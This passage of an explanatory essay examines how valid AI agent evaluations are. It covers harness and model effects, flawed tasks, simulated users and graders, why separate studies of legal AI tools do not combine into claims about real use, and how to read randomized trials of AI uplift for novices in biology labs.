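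These results apply to rankings. The scores were much less reliable on every benchmark, which matters when checking whether an agent exceeds a fixed threshold.

The estimates for single benchmarks are also based on few harnesses, with no more than three on any of the nine benchmarks. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, 13 models make up only 14 model-harness pairings, so just one model ran in both harnesses. The estimated interaction therefore depends heavily on the assumptions of the statistical model. Hardy and colleagues reduce this problem by also analysing all nine benchmarks together, since many of the same models and one harness appear on most of them.

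Hardy and colleagues put an 84% probability on harnesses differing more than models in which tasks they help solve. This seems to conflict with Liu and Han's reruns, in which changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the harness. The choice of harnesses may explain the difference. The leaderboard mixes general-purpose harnesses with ones built for a single benchmark, whereas Liu and Han compared three coding products.

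### Evidence on tasks, simulated users and graders

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) collects evidence on the other parts of an evaluation. It cites a review of ten agent benchmarks by Zhu and colleagues, which found flawed tasks in seven and flawed grading in seven. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed the airline tasks 38% of the time.

Simulated users can also distort results. Seshadri and colleagues compared them with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. The simulations made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones than they were. Simulated users were more polite and asked more questions than real ones. The average error was 11.7% for speakers of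 Standard American English and 20.3% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An evaluator who checked a simulated user only against speakers of Standard American English would miss the larger error.

Caban takes his figures on graders from a study by Gurram, which compared automated grading with two human judges. The study measured agreement using kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between the two human judges was 0.835. Against the human judgements, a single language model scored 0.567, a panel of three models scored 0.432, and a program that searched for particular strings of text scored 0.049.

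Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and related grading methods, and 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. He chose the papers to cover different kinds of failure, so the share is weak evidence about how common this is in the whole field.

A grading program that applies a fixed rule always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but that verdict can be wrong. For example, a rule that only checks for the word "Paris" in an answer about the capital of France will accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is." Finding this error requires comparing its verdicts with correct ones, because running the program again would give the same result.

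### Testing the product rule

Caban proposes that these weaknesses multiply:

total validity ≤ task validity × simulator validity × grader validity

If a hypothetical evaluation loses 30% of its validity through its tasks, 20% through its simulated users and 25% through its graders, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42 on its total validity. Caban calls the formula an unproved heuristic and does not calculate a total for any existing benchmark. Three of the four benchmarks he examines use fixed-rule graders, for which his measure of grader validity is undefined, and nobody has published the necessary comparison for the fourth.

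The three inputs are different kinds of quantity. Task validity measures how closely the mix of tasks matches an ideal mix. Simulator validity is a correlation between results with simulated and real users, and grader validity measures agreement between judges. Multiplying them doesn't give the probability of any event, unlike multiplying the success rates of a task's steps.

Caban's estimates for real benchmarks add another difficulty, because they replace the defined quantities with other researchers' published figures. For SWE-bench, he subtracts 41% from 100% to get a task validity of 0.59. The 41% is the share of leaderboard positions that changed when researchers added tests to the grader, and a few tasks can be enough to change an agent's position. It also reflects faults in grading, as Caban acknowledges, so multiplying 0.59 by a grader score would count those faults twice. His estimate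 for τ-bench's retail tasks uses the failure rate from its airline tasks.

Suppose, more favourably, that all three numbers were shares of the same set of tasks: the task is sound on 70% of them, the simulated user behaves realistically on 80%, and the grader is right on 75%. The share of tasks free of all three faults could then be anywhere from 25% to 70%, depending on how the faults overlap. If the faults were independent, it would be 42%, the product of the three shares, but it would be higher if the faults overlapped more.

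Independence is doubtful when models from one company write the tasks, play the users and grade the answers. Caban expects the formula to be too optimistic then, because checking each part separately can miss a bias the parts share. For example, a grader may give higher scores to the style of answer that a related model wrote the task to elicit. Shared faults can also make the formula too pessimistic if they affect the same tasks. His suggested cut-offs, such as redesigning any evaluation whose product is 0.30 or lower, have no firm basis while the direction of the error is unknown.

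A single figure for total validity also doesn't reflect which claim the evaluation is meant to support. If a grader adds 10 points to every agent's score, the reported success rates are wrong but the ranking is still correct. If it adds 10 points only to agents built on its own company's model, the ranking can be wrong too. A smaller average error can therefore do more damage to a ranking if it is unevenly spread across agents. Caban is right that strength in one part of the evaluation doesn't make up for weakness in another, but evaluators can act on that by reporting each check separately.

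### Which checks need a crossed design

Testing one part alone is enough to show whether it works as intended on known inputs. Evaluators need a crossed design to find out whether it behaves differently with different agents.

| Piece | What evaluators can check alone | What needs a crossed design |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Whether an agent that does nothing can pass | Whether the order of models depends on the kind of task |
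| Harness | Whether it passes tool results and long responses on intact | Whether it helps some models more than others |
| Simulated user | Whether it reveals information that it should withhold | Whether replacing it with real people changes the order of agents |
| Grader | Whether its verdicts on a sample of answers match those of experts | Whether its errors favour particular models |

The number of agent runs needed to test combinations of parts depends on which parts vary. A grader that works after the agent has finished doesn't affect what the agent does, so evaluators can save each agent's answers and give them all to every grader and to human experts without running the agents again. Harnesses and simulated users change what the agent sees and does next, so the agent has to attempt the tasks again for each new combination. For simulated users, Caban recommends having the agent attempt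 at least 50 tasks with both simulated and real users, with separate results for at least two groups of speakers.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the smallest useful crossed design has two models and two harnesses. Running each pairing twice to measure run-to-run variation takes eight runs of the task set. A second simulated user doubles this to 16, while a second grader requires no extra runs.

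The number of tasks limits what such a design can detect. Liu and Han estimate that one run per harness on 445 tasks gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points between two harnesses. An interaction between two models and two harnesses is a difference between two such differences, so with similar noise in each, it would have to be about 7 points to have the same chance of being detected. On 45 tasks, evaluators would detect even a 13-point difference between two harnesses only about half the time, so failing to find an interaction on a small set is weak evidence that there is none.

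If the software company will use only one model in one harness, it may not need to separate their effects. It can test that pairing repeatedly and check the simulated user and grader on that agent's own conversations and repairs. It needs the crossed design to decide whether a better score came from the model or the harness, or to predict the score of a pairing it hasn't tested. If it later replaces the model, the harness may not suit the new one, and a grader that judged the old model's repairs accurately may misjudge the new model's.

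## Joining separate studies into a claim about real use

The software company may not be able to run every test itself. Suppose a developer publishes a benchmark on which 80% of its agent's repairs were sound, and another firm reports that its engineers caught 90% of unsound repairs before release. Multiplying the 20% that were unsound by the 10% that engineers missed suggests that only 2% of repairs would reach users with a fault. Even if both studies are good, the 2% assumes that engineers catch this agent's mistakes as well as they caught the mistakes in the other firm's study, which neither study tested.

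Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, puts this problem in a general form. Let C₁ be an inference from a benchmark score to the quality of an AI system's drafts, and C₂ an inference from the quality of drafts to the quality of the finished work. Then

Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not imply Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Warr(C) means that the evidence for C is strong enough for its intended use. C₂ ∘ C₁ is the combined inference from the benchmark score to the finished work. Validity is a property of claims, so the combined inference needs its own evidence. Reynolds thinks this need is especially pressing for AI because developers test models, customers test products built from them, and often nobody observes the whole chain.

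### Five fields and two questions

Reynolds describes each study using five fields. In his main example, he compares a developer's benchmark of legal reasoning with a law firm's use of a product built on the same model.

| Field | Developer's benchmark | Law firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version of a language model | The model, a search tool for a legal database and a lawyer who reviews the result |
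| Population | Questions written from set templates | Two kinds of research request from the firm's files |
| Conditions | A fixed prompt, with the legal texts supplied | The firm's own database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Whether the answer is correct | Whether the finished memo still has a serious defect |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months |

The two columns differ in every field, though people might describe both as "legal tasks". The population field gives a rule for which cases count, so a reader can check whether two studies cover the same cases.

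To join two studies, an evaluator first checks whether they meet, meaning that the first study ends with the same five entries that the second begins with. If an entry differs, the evaluator needs separate evidence to connect the two. Even studies that meet may not support a combined claim, because they may rest on conflicting assumptions, or an average in one may hide something that affects the other. Studies that share test questions or use related models also provide less independent support than they seem to.

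### Two true percentages about legal research

In one of Reynolds's invented cases, a model answers 90% of a benchmark's legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos drafted by a product that searches a database. Suppose the product also overlooks a controlling case, one that the court would have to follow, on 20% of requests. A fifth of the finished memos would then have a serious defect, even though both percentages are still correct. Multiplying the percentages would not reveal the defect, because the benchmark didn't test searching and the lawyers checked only the citations that appeared in the memos.

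Companies that sell legal research tools similarly inferred that their tools would avoid hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact, because the tools search a database of legal documents before answering. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reported the first preregistered test of such tools, meaning that the researchers recorded their plan in advance. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They did better than GPT-4, but the improvement was much smaller than advertised.

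Citing the later journal version of the study, Reynolds adds that Thomson Reuters's answers were incomplete on more than 60% of queries. An incomplete answer can omit a controlling case without containing a false citation, so a promise about citations would not have covered this failure even if it were true. The tools date from 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current products.

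### Composition, convergence and replacement

Reynolds distinguishes three ways studies can relate to each other. In composition, the conclusion of one study is the starting point of the next. In convergence, separate studies support the same claim, but none depends on another's result. In replacement, evidence from the real setting makes the earlier study unnecessary for the decision.

He illustrates replacement with invented results for an employment-law group in Ontario. The group tests one product on 200 past requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee should receive. Two lawyers list the authorities each memo needs before they see any output. The group decides in advance to accept a kind of request only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos have a serious defect, and no reviewed memo contains a citation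 that cannot be traced to a source. The group also runs each request with irrelevant cases added to the product's search results.

| Requests (200 in each row) | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on the final defect rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 | 1 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | At most 3.11% | Undecided |
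| Notice period | 52 | 18 | At least 5.90% | Rejected |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | At least 8.41% | Rejected |

These results would support using the product for termination clauses, with review, until the model or database changes. They would not confirm the developer's benchmark, because the group tested only one product, and its single benchmark score couldn't predict which of the 400 requests would fail. To find out whether products with better benchmark scores have fewer defects, the group would have to test several products on the same requests. It can make its own decision without doing this, because it has measured the defects directly.

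Reynolds cites real results for convergence. Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had written for people. The scores correlated as the psychologists' theories predict. For example, models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism. This agreement is evidence about what the questionnaires measure, but it did not predict how the models behaved elsewhere. When the researchers observed the models in matching practical tasks, they found that the questionnaire scores ranked the models wrongly, and that for sexism and racism the order was reversed.

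### When review works better for one system than another

Combining two studies can lead to a wrong conclusion even when they match in all five fields. In an invented case modelled on one of Reynolds's, system A has a higher benchmark score than system B. Each system drafts 100 memos from the same requests, and the same lawyers review them all.

| System | Defective drafts | Caught in review | Defects predicted from the pooled catch rate | Actual remaining defects |
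|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| Both | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 |

The lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, or 90%. If the evaluators apply this pooled rate to each system, they will predict that 1% of A's memos and 4% of B's are still defective after review. The true figures are 5% and 0%, so they would recommend A when B is better. The predicted total for both systems is correct, so checking it would not expose the mistake.

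The lawyers might miss half of A's defects because A tends to leave out a relevant case, and nothing in the memo shows that it is missing. B invents citations, which the lawyers discover as soon as they look them up. In symbols, assuming that review never adds a defect,

P(final defect | score) = P(draft defect | score) × P(missed in review | draft defect, score)

For system A, this gives 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%. The pooled rate is P(missed in review | draft defect), which does not condition on the benchmark score. Evaluators can use it safely if, among defective drafts, the chance that review misses the defect does not depend on the score, a condition called conditional independence. Otherwise, the substitution can be right only if the errors cancel, as they do in the bottom row of the table.

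One could object that the studies actually fail to meet, because "defective draft" was too vague an outcome. Reynolds accepts that a more detailed description would turn the problem into a mismatch visible to anyone comparing the records, and he considers this a good repair. If the review study had reported catch rates of 50% for missing cases and 100% for invented citations, the evaluators could have predicted both systems' results correctly. But they would have had to suspect that the type of defect mattered, and the study would have had to record it.

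### Distinctions that an average erases

The same loss of detail can happen within one study. Reynolds imagines 100 questions that a model answers under normal conditions and again under altered ones, perhaps with irrelevant text added. He constructs three sets of results whose average change is zero:

- No question's score changes, and none carries a serious risk.
- Half of the scores rise by 0.20 and half fall by 0.20.
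- No score changes, but ten questions carry an expected loss of 0.80 both times.

Someone who sees only the average change cannot tell these cases apart. The average size of the changes, ignoring direction, is 0.20 in the second case and zero in the others, so it shows the instability but cannot distinguish harmless stability from ten persistent failures. A law firm that wants to know how often its memos will be seriously wrong needs the losses themselves.

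Reynolds tested whether statistical estimates could make this distinction, using simulated data with known true values. In one simulation, the same questions went badly under both conditions. The true change in the worst tenth was zero, and the true expected loss in the riskiest tenth was 0.80. His estimates were 0.0013 and 0.7911. The simulation shows that the two quantities can differ greatly and that detailed data can reveal both. It does not show how often real benchmarks hide such failures.

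A study by Zhang, Koyejo and Yang gives a real example of changes that cancel out. They added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and made 32 comparisons across models and benchmarks. The median net change was less than one percentage point, but individual scores moved by nearly seven points on average in the median comparison. The comparisons are not independent because they share questions and related models.

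Reynolds concludes that developers should keep results for individual questions, along with the prompts, tools and grading decisions. They do not need to publish all of it, since some may be private or commercially sensitive, but an auditor should be able to check the distinctions that a later user needs.

### Whether Kane's theory already contains the audit

Kane's method already requires evaluators to state their assumptions, including the assumption that two studies fit together, so Reynolds may seem to have renamed a familiar requirement. He concedes that his principle fills no gap in Kane's theory.

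His reply concerns how people assemble such arguments in practice. Kane writes that a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link, which assumes that the inferences form a chain. When different organizations have run the studies for different purposes, someone has to show first that they do. Generalizability theory doesn't show this, because it works within one design, and two separate designs may both lack the feature that would connect them. In Reynolds's audit, evaluators record the five fields, the assumptions, the supporting evidence and the changes that would require a new test for each join.

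This is a reasonable defence of a checklist, but it doesn't show that the checklist improves decisions. Reynolds's legal results are invented, and he proposes that researchers compare evaluators who use the audit with others who don't. He also admits that the audit can't identify every important difference by itself. In the case of systems A and B, someone who knows how lawyers review memos would have to suggest that missing cases are harder to catch. Evaluators can also narrow a failing claim until it passes, although writing the claim down before the test makes this harder.

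### Writing a protocol and doing the work

We can compare two real studies of whether AI could help untrained people carry out dangerous biology. In one, described in AISI's trends report, non-experts wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier AI models as for those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

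The news site Transformer widened this claim when its article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made a feasible protocol "almost five times more likely". AISI's figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 usually multiplies the chance of success by less. If 10% of the internet group had written feasible protocols, the AI group's rate would be about 34%, or 3.4 times as high. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's rate would be about 82%, or 1.6 times as high. AISI reports the ratio but neither group's success rate.

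The article also said that AISI had tested the capability in a real laboratory. AISI scored AI-generated protocols on a ten-point scale, then checked selected ones in a laboratory to validate the scores. This tests whether the written instructions can work, but not whether a novice could carry them out.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested novices' laboratory work directly in a randomized trial. They assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers, which normally screen for dangerous requests, were switched off. Participants attempted five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks.

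| Field | AISI's protocol experiment | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Non-experts using frontier AI models | Novices using models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, plus the internet |
| Population | Non-experts writing protocols for viral recovery | 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, attempting five tasks |
| Conditions | A writing task | Up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, without human guidance |
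| Outcome | A feasible written protocol | Completion of three core laboratory tasks |
| Period | A report covering models released by October 2025 | June to August 2025 |

In the trial, 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. This doesn't contradict AISI's result, because the two studies measured different outcomes. In a hypothetical case, AI raises the share of novices with a feasible protocol from 10% to 34%. Of those with a feasible protocol, half of the internet users complete the laboratory work, compared with 15% of the AI users. About 5% of each group then succeeds overall, even though many more of the AI users had a feasible protocol.

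The two groups could differ in this way if people who write a protocol without AI usually understand it better. The difference could also go the other way, since people with AI can keep asking for help while they work. Conditional independence is therefore as doubtful here as in the legal case. Researchers could test it by scoring each participant's protocol before the laboratory work begins.

Another experiment agrees with AISI's result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks to do on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Together, the two experiments strengthen the claim that AI helps novices with biology on a computer, but neither provides evidence about their work in a laboratory. Models working alone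 often outscored the novices who used them, so even for tasks on a computer, a model's benchmark score was a poor substitute for testing people with the model.

### What nine successes leave undecided

Only nine people completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial, four in the AI group and five in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of the internet group's to AI more than doubling it.

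Hong and colleagues had expected many more successes, and planned the trial around rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. A survey of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Four successes among 77 people make a true rate of 27% very unlikely, but the ratio of the two predicted rates, 2.25, lies inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial is therefore good evidence that the forecasters overestimated how many novices would succeed, but much weaker evidence that they overestimated the proportional benefit of AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because success was so rare, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

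They then combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they chose after seeing the data. It estimates that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing the core sequence of three tasks, the same model estimates 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is lower than the figure of about 2.9 that comes from cubing 1.42. Effects on single tasks can't simply be multiplied, because one person's results on them are related.

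AI appeared to help at earlier stages. The AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps recorded. On the cell-culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also finished about six days sooner. Participants chose which tasks to attempt and had to complete some before starting others, so Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results on individual tasks as clean measures of AI's effect.

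Active Site, the research organization that ran the trial, summarizes it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if a large effect means that mid-2025 models at least tripled novices' success. It is too strong if a doubling also counts as large, as it might for someone estimating the risk of a catastrophe. An earlier pilot, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared AI access with the internet alone, but it was too small to narrow the range of plausible effects.

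Even a precise result from the trial could not be applied directly to real misuse. Participants worked in an already equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately rather than as one complete project, which made success easier than it would be in reality. But a real group might include someone with experience or have more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst-case risk.

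### A hidden failure and newer models

A later analysis found that one of the trial's measures had obscured an important distinction. One core task required participants to choose the right components from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then assemble them by hand. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right components, but only 12 completed the task, which suggested that most of them had failed at the manual work.

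Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several components, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right components and a suitable method in their last attempt. The success rate for the manual step could therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The original measure recorded whether people had requested the right components, but it wasn't adequate for calculating how many failed at the next step.

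Using the new figure to predict what better AI advice would achieve means assuming that the people who chose the wrong components would have been just as good at the manual work as those who chose correctly. On that assumption, if all 60 people in the AI group who requested components had chosen correctly, 41% would have succeeded by hand, giving about 25 successes instead of 12. But the people who chose correctly may have been more careful at everything, in which case 25 is too high. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell from the trial how many of the others would have failed by hand anyway.

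They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written questions much better than the mid-2025 models did. They expect that future trials could find a larger benefit. However, their evidence is about the quality of the models' advice, and as of November 2026 nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial of novices using that year's models.

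AISI reports that in its internal studies, novices using AI succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Its summary does not give the number who succeeded or compare them with people who had only the internet. Heavier users may also have been more persistent. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavier use of AI did not significantly predict success at cell culture, although the estimate was again imprecise.

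A new trial could rely less on inference by recording both the advice participants received and the advice they followed. It would also need many more participants, or tasks at which more novices succeed. Easier tasks would give a more precise estimate, but the researchers would then have to show that AI's effect on those tasks carries over to the harder ones.
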